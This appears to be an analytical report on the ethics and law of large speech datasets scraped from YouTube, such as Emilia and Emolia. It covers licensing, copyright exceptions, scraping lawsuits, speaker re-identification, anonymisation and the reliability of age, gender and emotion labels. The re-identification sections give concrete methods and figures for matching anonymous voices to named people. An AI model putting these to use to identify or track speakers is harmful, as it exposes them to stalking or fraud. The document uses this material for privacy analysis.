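Version 4.0 of CC BY does not license publicity, privacy or similar personality rights. The licensor agrees not to assert any such rights of their own, as far as reuse requires, but cannot agree to this on anyone else's behalf. If a host licenses a video in which a nurse also speaks, he gives up his right to object on these grounds when somebody puts his voice in a dataset, but the nurse can still object to the use of hers.

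A guest interviewed in a video may also own some of the copyright. The US Copyright Office assumes that interviewer and interviewee each own their own words unless they have agreed otherwise. Agreeing to an interview surely implies permission to broadcast it, but it is much less clear that this lets the host license the guest's answers to everyone. Professional podcasters often have guests sign a release, which can settle the matter, but most people who film their friends do not.

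| Interest in the recording | Who normally holds it | Effect of the host's CC BY licence |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the recording and the host's words | Host | Reuse allowed with credit |
| Copyright in the guest's answers | Often the guest | None, unless she let the host license them |
| Host's privacy and publicity rights | Host | Given up as far as reuse requires, under version 4.0 |
| Guest's privacy and publicity rights | Guest | None |
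| Ban on downloading from YouTube | YouTube | None |

In 2007 Virgin Mobile used a photograph of Alison Chang, a Texas schoolgirl, in an Australian advertising campaign. Her church youth counsellor had taken it and posted it on Flickr under a Creative Commons licence that allowed commercial use. Her family sued, but a Texas court dismissed the case because it had no jurisdiction over the Australian company, so it never decided whether the licence protected Virgin.

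*Large image datasets* (2020), a critique of the image collections used to train computer vision, starts from the Chang case and describes a "Creative Commons fallacy", the mistake of treating an open licence as proof of consent. It quotes Creative Commons' own statement that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy". The criticism applies to LAION's ethics statement for Emolia, which relies on its sources' copyright licences where a reader would expect it to discuss the speakers.

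### Versions and credit

YouTube introduced its Creative Commons option in 2011 with version 3.0, which YODAS2 also uses. He and colleagues built Emilia-YODAS from YODAS2 but put it under version 4.0, which they describe on Emilia's dataset page as the "same license family". The versions are similar, but someone who redistributes a recording cannot change its licence, so clips from videos under version 3.0 stay under that version. He and colleagues can apply version 4.0 only to what they added.

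In version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences, the licensor promises not to object if users get round technical protections to exercise their rights. Version 3.0 has no such promise, so an uploader who used it has more room to complain about how a dataset maker obtained the file, even though the licence allows copying.

Both versions of CC BY require credit. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a legal study of copyright in AI systems, lists the duties: keep the creator's identification, state whether the work has been changed, and keep the licence notice. Pleias published the necessary details with its transcripts, but none of the seven fields in Emilia's sample clip record holds them. The study also argues that a model that copies from CC BY material without credit falls outside the licence, insofar as the model counts as a derivative work. It is doubtful that a speech model does, since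 it rarely repeats a recording. The argument is much stronger against a dataset, which contains the recordings.

These duties protect the uploader. Crediting the podcast's host may even make the nurse easier to find, because the channel name leads straight to the episode where she gives her own name.

### Licences that uploaders had no right to give

A Creative Commons label is not valid if the uploader did not own the video. *The Common Pile v0.1* used hand-picked YouTube channels for this reason, and excluded the two million videos that Pleias had listed. *Common Corpus* (2025), another large collection of open text for training language models, used the transcripts of those videos. Both projects aimed to use only material that people were free to share, but they disagreed about whether YouTube's label was good enough evidence.

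*The Common Pile* makes the stronger argument, but neither project measured how many licence labels are wrong. *The Common Pile* acknowledges that finding every such error is very hard and that some may remain in its own data. A small team could count the mislabelled videos in a random sample from YODAS, which would resolve much of the disagreement.

A single video can also contain material with different owners. *Common Corpus* cites earlier attempts to find Creative Commons material on the web, which struggled because a licence on a page may cover only one of the items on it. A video has the same problem when the uploader talks over a film clip or plays someone else's interview. YouTube applies one licence to the whole file, but the speech a diarization program extracts may come from a part the uploader did not own.

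Licensing errors spread as others reuse the data. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences from datasets to models to applications and looked for material that had no stated licence at first but acquired one later. The top 10 per cent of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5 per cent of such changes between dataset and model. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection for training image software, has no known licence.

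That method would miss a stolen video on YouTube, because its licence is wrong from the start and stays the same in each later dataset. The finding about concentration is still encouraging. Emilia-YODAS draws on YODAS2, and Emolia draws on Emilia-YODAS, so checking ownership once, in YODAS2, would improve all three, provided that the later teams also removed the clips that failed.

### Copyright exceptions

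Where no licence applies, dataset makers may still rely on exceptions in copyright law. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has two for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The first lets research organisations copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and contracts cannot override it. The second lets anyone, including companies, copy works for mining unless the owner has expressly reserved the rights, which for online material must be done by machine-readable means. Contracts can limit this exception.

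A European university can reasonably argue that YouTube's download ban cannot stop it from copying material for research, although YouTube could answer that scrapers do not have lawful access. The university must also keep its copies secure. Both exceptions cover copying but not publication. German law lets researchers share their copies with a limited circle of people for joint research, and with individual outsiders who check the quality of the work. Emilia is open to anyone who registers, which goes well beyond a limited circle.

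*Kneschke v LAION*, the leading case, concerned only copying. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock agency's website while building LAION-5B. LAION had used the file to check whether the picture matched its caption, and published only the link. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 under the research exception. The city's higher regional court dismissed his appeal in December 2025. It held that the general mining exception also applied, because Kneschke had not shown that the plain-language ban in the agency's terms was machine-readable in 2021, when LAION made its copy. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

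The case helps teams that analyse recordings and publish links and labels, as planned for Emilia2, much more than teams that publish audio. The ruling on machine-readable bans may also matter less for newer datasets, because software can now look up the training status of any YouTube video. An uploader who deliberately turned the setting off could argue that they had reserved their rights, but one who left the default unchanged has not expressly reserved any rights.

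Fair use in the United States is more flexible and less predictable. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the work. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books by training language models on them. The judge in the Anthropic case did not excuse the company's library of pirated copies, and the judge in the Meta case thought that such training would often be unlawful because of its effect on the market. In September 2026 the Third Circuit appeals court rejected ROSS Intelligence's fair use defence for training a legal search tool on a competitor's summaries of court cases.

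None of these companies had published its training material. A dataset maker who releases clips distributes copies as well as analysing them, and has to defend both. The best defence would be that the clips do not compete with the original, because ten-second fragments with the music removed are no substitute for watching a podcast. That argument is plausible for conversation but weaker for audiobooks and drama, which make up a good part of Emilia and whose performers could sell recordings to companies that build synthetic voices.

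Chinese law looks less favourable to collectors, according to the law firm Han Kun, which considers it very likely that storing protected works on a server during training infringes the right of reproduction.

### Lawsuits by creators

Journalists uncovered much of what outsiders know about scraping by companies. In July 2024 Proof News reported that Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic and others had trained on subtitles from 173,536 YouTube videos, which they got from a public dataset. 404 Media then revealed that Nvidia had scraped YouTube and other platforms on a huge scale for a video model project called Cosmos.

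Within weeks David Millette, a YouTube creator, sued Nvidia on behalf of himself and others. *Nvidia Sued for Scraping YouTube After 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2024) reports that he accused the company of unjust enrichment and of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law. American copyright owners must normally register a work before they can sue for infringement, and few YouTubers register their videos, which may explain why Millette did not lead with copyright. State-law claims avoid that requirement, but copyright law may displace them if the complaint is really about copying, a difficulty X met in its case against Bright Data.

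Later plaintiffs have relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to a work. In January 2026 the company behind the YouTube channel h3h3Productions and the owners of two golf channels sued Snap, the maker of Snapchat, after similar suits against Nvidia, Meta and ByteDance. They alleged that Snap had bypassed YouTube's protections to download videos listed in HD-VILA-100M, a Microsoft research dataset that consists of links. Releasing a dataset as links passes this legal risk on to its users, who download the videos themselves.

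The outcome of such claims depends on whether YouTube's protection controls access to videos or only makes copying harder. YouTube scrambles the addresses of its video files, and programs such as yt-dlp work them out. Defendants can argue that the scrambling does not control access, because anybody may watch a public video. The 1998 law does not punish individuals for getting round a copy control. Creators answer that watching a stream in the player and obtaining the file are different kinds of access. In early 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California accepted enough of that argument to let a claim go forward in a dispute between two YouTubers, but decided only that the claim was plausible.

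US law sets damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Several courts, including the federal appeals court for California, treat the ban on circumvention as separate from infringement, so fair use may be no defence. If a court counted each download as one act, damages for the four million videos in YODAS v3 would total at least $800 million. The team's best defence would be the videos' Creative Commons licences, because circumvention is a breach only if the copyright owner did not authorise the access, and a licence to copy arguably implies permission to obtain the file. The original half of Emilia is not covered by such licences.

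These claims all belong to video owners. The nurse could bring one only if she owned the copyright in her answers. The grandmother would probably have to persuade her grandson to sue, because he made the recording.

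## Whether speakers in a released dataset can be identified

Neither Emilia's records nor the data that LAION added for Emolia include speakers' names. Leaving out names protects speakers only as long as nobody can easily work out who they are. Researchers use the term re-identification for linking an unnamed clip to the person who spoke. This can be done using a link to the source video, what the person says, the sound of their voice or, if the dataset includes video, their face.

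### Links, words and faces

Anyone can open a YouTube link and see the channel, title and description, which for an interview usually name the guest. A URL-only release lets uploaders withdraw a video by deleting it, but it also shows every user where the speech came from. Emilia's clips have only a speaker number, although the project publishes its source addresses in a separate list. A link exposes some speakers much more than others. The page names the retired nurse on the podcast, but it may not mention a flatmate talking in the background.

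Speakers can also identify themselves by mentioning their names, streets, employers or illnesses. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) caution in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, their report on a contest in disguising voices, that even a perfect disguise may not protect people whose names, locations or contacts become known some other way.

People can be identified from their speech even when it contains no such details. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (Dufour, Magron and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment that re-identified some speakers in the contest's test recordings from their words alone. Those speakers were reading audiobooks, so the book was probably the clue. Someone who talks about the same model railway in every video provides a similar clue. Asking people to be discreet helps only a little. The organisers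 of the Switchboard and Mixer phone calls told callers to withhold personal information, but some Mixer interviewers then encouraged them to tell stories about their past. Leschanowsky and colleagues add that background noise can reveal a speaker's surroundings, which a transcript would not show.

Faces can identify speakers only in datasets with video, so they pose no risk in Emilia or Emolia. For VoxCeleb, the Oxford team supplied YouTube addresses, time stamps and face detections, according to the licence text in Praat's *VoxCeleb CC-BY-4.0 license*. To build the dataset, the team took a list of celebrities from existing face datasets, downloaded videos of them, tracked the faces on screen and checked each speaker's identity by face. By 2017, a university group could therefore automatically identify more than a thousand named people in YouTube videos.

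### How voice matching works

Speaker verification software computes an embedding for each of two recordings and scores their similarity, usually with the cosine formula given earlier. It compares the score *s* with a threshold θ, which the operator chooses, and treats the recordings as one person's if *s* is at least θ. It can make two kinds of mistake:

false accept rate = (different-speaker pairs with *s* ≥ θ) / (all different-speaker pairs)

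false reject rate = (same-speaker pairs with *s* < θ) / (all same-speaker pairs)

A speaker verification system makes a false accept when it matches recordings of two different people, and a false reject when it fails to match two recordings of the same person. Raising the similarity threshold for a match reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. Researchers compare systems by their equal error rate, which is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal.

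*VoxAging* (Ai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared seven voice systems, and the best had an equal error rate of 0.57 per cent on VoxCeleb. That figure comes from the benchmark's original test list, which covers only 40 speakers, mostly American men, all with names beginning with E.

The team then tested the same systems on VoxAging, a harder dataset that it had collected from YouTube and Bilibili. VoxAging contains 7,522 hours of video of 293 people, sampled weekly for up to 17 years, so the team could compare recordings of one person made years apart. The team also tested a face recognition model, ArcFace, on the same people. The table gives equal error rates in per cent for ArcFace and for three of the four voice systems that did best on VoxCeleb.

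| System | VoxCeleb | English, no gap | English, ten-year gap | Mandarin, no gap | Mandarin, four-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERes2Net-large (voice) | 0.57 | 2.89 | 3.87 | 10.52 | 13.72 |
| CAM++ (voice) | 0.65 | 3.72 | 4.80 | 12.53 | 16.37 |
| ECAPA-TDNN (voice) | 0.86 | 4.07 | 5.36 | 11.15 | 14.75 |
| ArcFace (face) | not tested | 0.31 | 1.52 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

A change of material caused more errors than ageing did. The best voice system made five times as many errors on new English videos as on VoxCeleb, and a ten-year gap between recordings then increased errors by about a third. The systems did much worse on Mandarin, probably because they were trained mainly on English-speaking celebrities. Noise, equalisation and short clips can also make one person's recordings sound like two people's.

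Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the dataset, since Ai and colleagues used software to sort the clips by person. That software included ArcFace and ECAPA-TDNN, which they later tested, and this probably makes the face results in particular look better than they should. The gap between the face and voice results is so wide, though, that speakers are almost certainly easier to identify in a dataset with video than in one with sound alone.

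### One clip against a million voices

An equal error rate describes a comparison between two recordings. To name an unknown speaker, someone has to compare a clip with many known voices, and mistakes that are rare in one comparison add up. Suppose a searcher has one clip and a collection of 1,000,000 named voices, including the speaker's. The software finds the right voice 95 per cent of the time and has a false accept rate of 0.01 per cent. (That is a strict setting. At a false accept rate of 0.57 per cent, the search would return 5,700 wrong people.)

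false matches ≈ 999,999 × 0.0001 ≈ 100

precision = 0.95 / (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

The search returns about 100 strangers and usually the speaker too, so its precision, the share of matches that are correct, is about 1 per cent.

Gender and age labels seem to make identification much easier. If the collection divides evenly between two genders and six age bands, a search limited to one gender and one band covers about 83,000 voices. At the same false accept rate, the search returns about 8 strangers, and the precision is 0.95 / (0.95 + 8.3), or about 10 per cent.

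The real gain is smaller because the false accept rate is an average over all pairs, including those the software hardly ever confuses, such as a young man and an old woman. Most of the original 100 strangers would therefore share the speaker's sex and approximate age, and the filter would keep them. If all 100 did, the filter would remove none and the precision would stay at 1 per cent. The true figure lies between 1 and 10 per cent. The VoxAging results fit this explanation. The best voice system's equal error rate was 2.89 per cent for all the English speakers together, but 3.54 per cent for men and 4.15 per cent for women tested separately.

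If a label is wrong, a filter that relies on it discards the true speaker and leaves only strangers. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, trained classifiers on VoxCeleb2 and tested them on single clips. The classifiers got gender right 99 per cent of the time, but age only 76 per cent, with three age bands. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finding the true speaker falls from 95 per cent to 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.76, or about 71 per cent. Six age bands would produce more mistakes than three.

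Even so, the searcher has narrowed a million candidates to about a hundred. Other clues may then be enough to identify the speaker, for example if she mentions that she is a retired nurse in a small town. The searcher can also rank the matches by score and may have more than one clip of the voice.

Dufour and colleagues tested how much the ranking and the extra speech matter. They used Common Voice, whose volunteers appear under code numbers, and ran the recordings through programs that disguise the voice. They then checked whether the highest-scoring match was the right person:

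*s*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) > max over *j* ≠ *i* of *s*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the embedding of person *i*'s unknown speech, *y*ᵢ is the embedding of that person's known speech, and *y*ⱼ is the embedding of known speech by each other person *j* in the collection. The test covered 4,949 volunteers and collections of 21 to 22,024 voices, with 55 attempts per person.

Although every recording was disguised, the software identified most of the volunteers in all 55 attempts when it had five sentences, but almost never when it had one. This was a deliberately hard test of the disguise, because the matching software had trained on speech disguised by the same program. Volunteers may also record many sentences in one sitting, which would make their clips easier to link than clips from different videos. The effect of more speech is still very large, and in Emilia one speaker number often covers several clips.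 A calculation for one clip can therefore understate the risk of identification for someone who talks for an hour.

This assumes that the searcher's collection includes the speaker. A grandmother who appears in one family video probably isn't in it, so the search would return only strangers, and the searcher could not easily tell that the matches were wrong. Those strangers would be at risk if the searcher meant to harm the speaker. Frequent uploaders are much easier to find, but most already publish under their own names. Identification would probably do the most harm to people who post anonymously but have spoken under their real names elsewhere, such as a streamer who uses a nickname and once gave a recorded talk at work.

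### Datasets that make matching easier

VoxCeleb names its speakers, 1,251 in the first release and 6,112 in the second. This does little extra harm to celebrities, since anyone can find named recordings of them. It affects other people indirectly, because researchers used it to build good voice-matching software and gave much of it away. Praat, a free program for analysing speech, includes an embedding model trained on VoxCeleb2. Oxford has since replaced the public download link with a privacy notice, but the models remain available.

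VoxAging has few speakers, but it averages about 26 hours of face and voice recordings for each, in roughly 9,000 segments. The team also labelled the recordings with transcripts, emotions and estimated ages. Some groups are so small that a few facts nearly identify a person. For instance, 23 of the Mandarin speakers are women, and only ten of the English speakers are over 60.

The team chose channels with long runs of good-quality video, so most of these people are presumably committed uploaders who are not trying to hide their identity. They may still not expect strangers to study how their voices age. The study is useful for voice-based login systems, which must keep recognising customers as they get older. It also shows that a voice recording becomes less identifying only slowly. In a sample of 20 speakers, similarity to the first recording took about ten years to fall below 0.5 for English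 and about eight years for Mandarin.

Emolia raises the risk in another way, because LAION released a speaker embedding with each of its 71.78 million clips. Emilia's speaker numbers apply only within a single recording, but embeddings can link a speaker's clips across recordings. LAION's *EmoNet*, the page for its annotation toolkit, recommends using embeddings to group the clips from each unknown speaker and give the group a made-up identity. It describes timbre, which these embeddings capture, as the unique "fingerprint" of a voice, which stays the same whether the speaker is happy or angry. However the law treats such a measurement, this description is hard to reconcile with the ethics statement by Schuhmann and colleagues, which does not mention the embeddings.

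Linking a speaker's clips can harm them even if nobody learns their name at first. A woman might mention her town in one video, an illness in another and her first name in a third. Each clip alone reveals little about her, but the details together may fit only one person. Emolia would also attach 40 emotion scores to each clip.

LAION overstates how reliable this grouping is. On its toolkit's page, it claims that each cluster represents one speaker but gives no error rate. The 3,000 clusters LAION used to balance Emolia average about 24,000 clips each, so they represent types of voice, not individual people. At a false accept rate of 0.01 per cent, searching all 71.78 million clips for one person would also return about 7,200 clips of other people. If the dataset held 200 clips of that person and the software found 190 of them, fewer than 3 per cent of the results would be right.

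Since anyone with the audio can compute embeddings, the release gives little to a determined searcher who already has Emilia. It does help people with less time or equipment, because they don't have to process 215,600 hours of speech. Embeddings are also much easier to copy. At 192 numbers per clip, the size Rahman and colleagues used in their experiment, a full set would take up about 55 gigabytes, compared with 4.5 terabytes for Emilia-Large. If a speaker gets a clip deleted, anyone who kept a copy of its embedding can still use it to match her voice.

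LAION could have used the embeddings to choose a balanced selection and then kept them private. Some later uses require information about which clips share a speaker. LAION's *Emolia-HQ*, for example, pairs clips by the same speaker so that others can train models for voice conversion and expressive speech synthesis. A list of pairs would be enough for that, and it would reveal less than embeddings, which anyone can compare with recordings from outside the dataset.

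### Disguising voices before release

The VoicePrivacy Challenges, which began in 2020, test how well voice anonymisation hides a speaker's identity while keeping the words. In the 2024 challenge, 13 teams submitted 36 systems. The organisers assume a strong attacker who has several recordings of each known speaker and a copy of the anonymisation program. The attacker anonymises those recordings and trains speaker-matching software on anonymised speech, so that it learns to match speakers by any identifying traits that remain.

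The attacker's equal error rate then measures privacy, and a higher rate means more privacy. At 50 per cent the attacker does no better than chance. The 2024 contest had four categories, with minimum rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, and ranked the systems in each by how well software could still recognise the words and the speaker's emotion. The organisers scored emotion by averaging the share of clips recognised correctly for anger, happiness, sadness and a neutral tone, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

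The strongest way to disguise a speaker's voice is to transcribe the speech and have a synthetic voice read the text. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), a review, describes this method as near-perfect for anonymity but not for preserving emotion. Voice conversion, the main alternative, keeps more of the original delivery but also more traces of the speaker. A team at Johns Hopkins University combined the two by choosing between them at random for each utterance, so that it could adjust the balance between anonymity and preserving the original delivery.

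This trade-off nearly defeats the purpose of a dataset like Emilia. Having software transcribe a conversation and read it back removes most of the pauses and stumbles that Emilia's makers wanted, and a laboratory could produce similar audio from any transcript. Anonymisation is better suited to the many uses that need only the words or a rough idea of the mood.

The loss of naturalness is less clear. The 2020 and 2022 contests included listening tests of naturalness and intelligibility, but the 2024 contest used only software to evaluate systems. *LiveAnon* (2026) and *Listen to the Features* (2026), which describe newer systems, also report word errors, emotion recognition and equal error rates under the 2026 rules. A recogniser may transcribe flat, robotic speech accurately, so low word errors do not show that a disguised voice sounds human.

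LiveAnon disguises speakers by giving them all the voice of one volunteer from the VCTK studio corpus, copied from three seconds of a single recording. The volunteer presumably did not expect their voice to be used this way.

A privacy score is also only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. In 2025 the organisers held a contest for attackers, and Dufour and colleagues conclude from it that earlier tests had severely underestimated the risk. The 2026 contest uses a stronger attacker, trained first on a large amount of voice-converted speech. *LiveAnon* therefore warns that its results under the 2024 and 2026 rules are not directly comparable. In another contest, on tracing the source speaker, six teams had to decide whether two converted clips came from the same original voice. Dataset makers have to rely on imperfect tests, but a clip that resists matching today may not resist next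 year's software, and nobody can re-disguise copies that others have already downloaded.

Anonymisation can also fail to protect some speakers even when the average score is good. Dufour and colleagues tested two anonymisation programs against three kinds of matching software, with one, three or five sentences per speaker, for a total of 18 combinations. In most of them, many speakers were almost always linked correctly and many others almost never. The speakers most at risk varied between combinations. Only 5 of the 4,949 volunteers were among the easiest to link in all 18, but 4,300 were among the easiest in at least one. A dataset maker therefore cannot identify the speakers most at risk in advance, and remove them, without knowing which software an attacker will use.

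Some of a speaker's traits can also be detected after the voice is disguised. Rahman and colleagues tried to re-identify 72 celebrities without comparing voices. They used classifiers to guess each person's gender, age band, accent and profession from one clip, then picked a known speaker with the same four traits, at random if there were several. This identified the right person 33 per cent of the time on ordinary speech and 18 to 29 per cent on disguised speech, compared with 1.4 per cent for a random guess.

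These figures come from a list of 72 people, and the method would do much worse with a million. The results for matching disguised clips against the celebrities' true traits also look wrong. The team reported 38 per cent success for one anonymisation program, but success requires all four guesses to be right, and the classifiers guessed the profession correctly only 26 per cent of the time on that program's output. The more cautious conclusion, that disguising a voice does not reliably hide the person's other traits, still seems sound.

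### Whether anyone has done it

No published study appears to document an outsider naming an anonymous speaker from an open speech corpus. The experiments described here all used speakers whose identities or code numbers the researchers already had, because they needed them to score the results. VoxCeleb and Common Voice have been available for years, and if such attacks were common, some would probably have come to light.

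This is only modestly reassuring, because a stalker or fraudster would not publish the result, and a victim would have little reason to suspect a dataset. Few people have studied the risk, either. Leschanowsky and colleagues know of no attempt to assess the risk of re-identification in Switchboard and Mixer, although those recordings come with detailed information about the callers. But someone who wants to find a person on YouTube can usually search the site directly and will seldom need a dataset.

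The closest known case involved private recordings. In July 2019 the Flemish public broadcaster VRT reported that it had obtained more than a thousand recordings from Google's voice assistant. Its journalists found some of the speakers from addresses and other personal details in the recordings, without needing voice-matching software. They then played these people the recordings of their own voices.

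## What age, gender and emotion labels measure, and what they add to the risk

Anyone who identifies the speaker in a clip also gets the labels attached to it. In Emolia-Balanced, these include an age range, a gender and scores for forty emotions. Software usually matches human judgments of whether a voice is male or female, and it estimates an adult's age to within several years. It is least reliable on emotion, where trained listeners often disagree too.

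### Age

An age label estimates how old a voice sounds, which is not always how old the speaker is. *Emilia2* sorts voices into five age bands using estimates from two programs. The paper reports testing this method and some alternatives on 385 clips whose ages people had checked, but gives no accuracy figure for any method.

One of the two programs comes from Tiantian Feng of the University of Southern California. In *Vox-Profile*, Feng, Lee and colleagues (2025) call estimating exact ages ill-posed, because sex, anatomy and speaking habits all affect how a voice ages and because human listeners judge age only in broad intervals. They use three groups instead, with boundaries at 30 and 60. They say a voice changes little between about 18 and 60, so it is unclear what difference in sound Emilia2's boundary at 43 marks. The same objection applies to their own boundary at 30.

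Marmor and colleagues measured age errors on four datasets with known ages. When they trained and tested their best model on the same kind of recording, it was wrong by an average of 4.6 years for read English sentences and 7.3 years for celebrity interviews, the material most like in-the-wild speech. When they trained it on three of the datasets and tested it on the fourth, its average error was 7.6 years for parliamentary speech and 14.2 years for another dataset. A dataset maker who runs a ready-made classifier on downloaded video faces a similar mismatch between the recordings used for training and those being labelled.

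Errors of this size matter most near the edge of a band. If they follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with an average size of 7.3 years, Emilia2's method would put a 30-year-old in the 18-to-42 band about 83 per cent of the time, but a 40-year-old in the 43-to-59 band about 37 per cent of the time.

The models were also poor at tracking how one person ages. Given recordings of the same legislator made up to 14 years apart, models trained to estimate age in the usual way put the difference in age at only a year or two. They had learned how voices differ between older and younger people, but not how one person's voice changes with age.

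There is very little evidence on age labels for older speakers. Changes in the voice after 60 depend partly on health, so two people of 70 can sound very different in age, and errors are probably larger. Marmor and colleagues give no separate figure for this group, which is a problem because a shortage of elderly voices is one of the reasons for labelling age.

In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of 278 American children, aged about 5 to 11, to three general-purpose audio models and asked whether the speaker was over 13. The models wrongly answered yes 2.5 to 42.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the recording, and each judged some of the children to be over 18. The models often did much worse on short clips. OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview was wrong on 2.5 per cent of answers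 about 30-second clips, but 42.5 per cent when the team cut the clips to six seconds. Clips in the Emilia dataset averaged just under ten seconds in its makers' test.

General-purpose audio models like these now produce many of the labels in speech datasets. LAION used one for Emolia-Balanced, and *SmoothConv and DuplexConv* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to tag emotion, age and gender in two datasets of Mandarin conversations from online platforms. But these three models are not the classifiers that labelled Emilia2, and two of them are no longer their makers' newest. Purpose-built software can also sort children's speech into age groups fairly well.

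Stewart and colleagues also found a fault that could spoil a large labelling job unnoticed. A software library encoded their audio twice, so Gemini received an unreadable string instead of each recording. It still returned confident age estimates for most clips, averaging 36.8 years for children whose real average age was 7.4, and described their voices as those of mature adults. The team spent months testing other explanations. They could tell something was wrong because they knew the children's ages, which the maker of a scraped dataset does not know.

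### Gender

Gender is the easiest of the three labels for software to assign, at least by the usual tests. Marmor and colleagues' classifier was right for 99.9 per cent of the speech they tested from members of the Israeli parliament. The classifier used for Emilia2 was right 93.6 per cent of the time on clean read speech in nine languages. Emilia2 reports no test on the podcasts and livestreams that the classifier labelled, where noise and laughter probably make the task harder. If the error rate were the same for the 4.77 million examples with written voice descriptions, about 300,000 of those descriptions would give the wrong gender.

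Dataset makers mean different things by a gender label. Emilia2 uses the categories female, male and child, Emolia-Balanced labels "gender presentation", and Feng and colleagues predict biological sex. All three rely on much the same acoustic features, chiefly pitch and resonance. Feng and colleagues use two classes and acknowledge that some voices do not fit them, especially those of young children and people with atypical voices.

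Some adults' voices fall between the male and female classes. *Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices* (2024) cites a study in which non-binary speakers' average pitch and vocal resonances lay between those of cisgender men and women. A classifier with two adult categories must put such a voice in one of them. The classifiers behind these datasets seem to have no published error rates for transgender or non-binary speakers. It is also unclear what counts as an error, because a classifier that tags a trans woman's voice as male may correctly describe how she sounds to most strangers but still be wrong about her gender.

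Using only two gender categories also hides failures in speech recognition. *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (2024) compared speech recognition for men and for people who identify as neither male nor female. Whisper did much worse for the second group in German, but there was no gap in English. The paper used few recordings and calls the analysis exploratory. A female-or-male classifier could not have supplied the labels for this comparison.

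Audio language models introduce another kind of error because they process the words as well as the voice. *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) tested models that take in speech and reply in speech, using synthetic voices so that the topic could change while the voice stayed the same. When the topic went against a stereotype about the speaker's gender, one model inferred gender from the topic and got it wrong for most such speakers in all three languages tested. Emilia2 mostly avoids this problem because its gender labels come from a classifier that works on the sound. The labels in Emolia-Balanced come from an audio language model, which may have the same fault.

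### What an emotion label refers to

When an actress delivers an angry line, the emotion she feels, the one she means to convey and the one a listener hears can all differ. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) records where the labels in 35 emotion datasets came from. In all seven in-the-wild datasets, the labels are listeners' judgements. In most of the acted datasets, they are the emotions the actors intended to express. None of the 35 has labels for what the speakers felt.

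Emolia's scores are one step further from what the speaker felt, because they come from software that LAION trained to imitate such judgements. If the classifier gives the line about Los Angeles described earlier a high distress score, that probably reflects a performance, and it is not evidence of the actor's state of mind.

Psychologists disagree about how much a voice could reveal about emotion, even in principle. Basic-emotion theory, associated with Paul Ekman, holds that humans evolved a small set of emotions, such as anger, fear and sadness, each with a characteristic expression that people everywhere can recognise. If so, an angry voice is good evidence of anger unless the speaker is acting or hiding something, and a good enough classifier could detect it. Lisa Feldman Barrett argues instead that the brain constructs each emotion from bodily sensations, past experience and learned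 concepts in a particular situation. Angry people may shout, go quiet or laugh, and a shout may also express excitement. On her account, a six-second clip lacks most of the information needed to identify the speaker's emotion.

The disagreement is about whether each emotion has its own signal in the voice, clear enough to recognise without context. In *VoiceNet*, Schuhmann and colleagues compared eleven models with experts' ratings of 40 emotions. The best model's correlation with the experts was above 0.5 for anger, distress, impatience and sadness, but no higher than 0.29 for doubt, interest, jealousy and sexual lust. So a few emotions have a recognisable sound, which supports Ekman's view, while many of the forty have hardly any. Barrett's supporters can reply that listeners may agree on what anger sounds like because they share a convention, so their agreement does not show that the speaker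 was angry. They are right about dataset labels, because these tests compare software with listeners' judgements and never with what the speaker felt.

Software is often wrong even when judged against human labels. The Emilia2 paper tests its seven-emotion classifier on four sets of podcasts and television dialogue that people had labelled. The table gives the percentage it got right for all clips and for those where its confidence was at least 0.7.

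| Test set | Language | All clips | Confident clips | Confident clips, each emotion counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast | English | 49 | 72 | 54 |
| MELD | English | 53 | 71 | 52 |
| M3ED | Mandarin | 53 | 73 | 59 |
| BIIC-Podcast | Mandarin | 57 | 79 | 55 |

The last column is lower because the classifier does worse on rarer emotions. Only 20 to 29 per cent of clips passed the confidence threshold, and the team sensibly leaves the rest unlabelled. In Emolia, by contrast, every clip has a score for all 40 emotions.

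Results from audio language models depend on how the user words the request. Zhang and colleagues tried five prompts with Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio on the 35 datasets. On eleven of them, the best and worst prompts differed by more than 20 points out of 100. Asking the model to transcribe the speech first improved its results on six of the seven in-the-wild datasets but lowered them on most of the acted ones, where actors often say the same sentence in several moods. The model evidently relies on the words when it can, which is a reasonable way to guess a mood but means the label no longer describes the voice alone.

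### How often listeners agree

Since listeners provide the standard for emotion labels, it matters how far they agree. Researchers usually measure this with Fleiss' kappa, for which *Human-Guided Reasoning with Large Language Models for Vietnamese Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) gives the formula:

κ = (P̄ − P̄ₑ) / (1 − P̄ₑ)

Here P̄ is the share of pairs of raters who agree about a clip, averaged over all clips. P̄ₑ is the share that would agree if raters chose labels at random, using each label as often as it appears in the real ratings. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the Vietnamese study, three raters labelled speech as angry, calm or panicked, and their kappa was 0.857.

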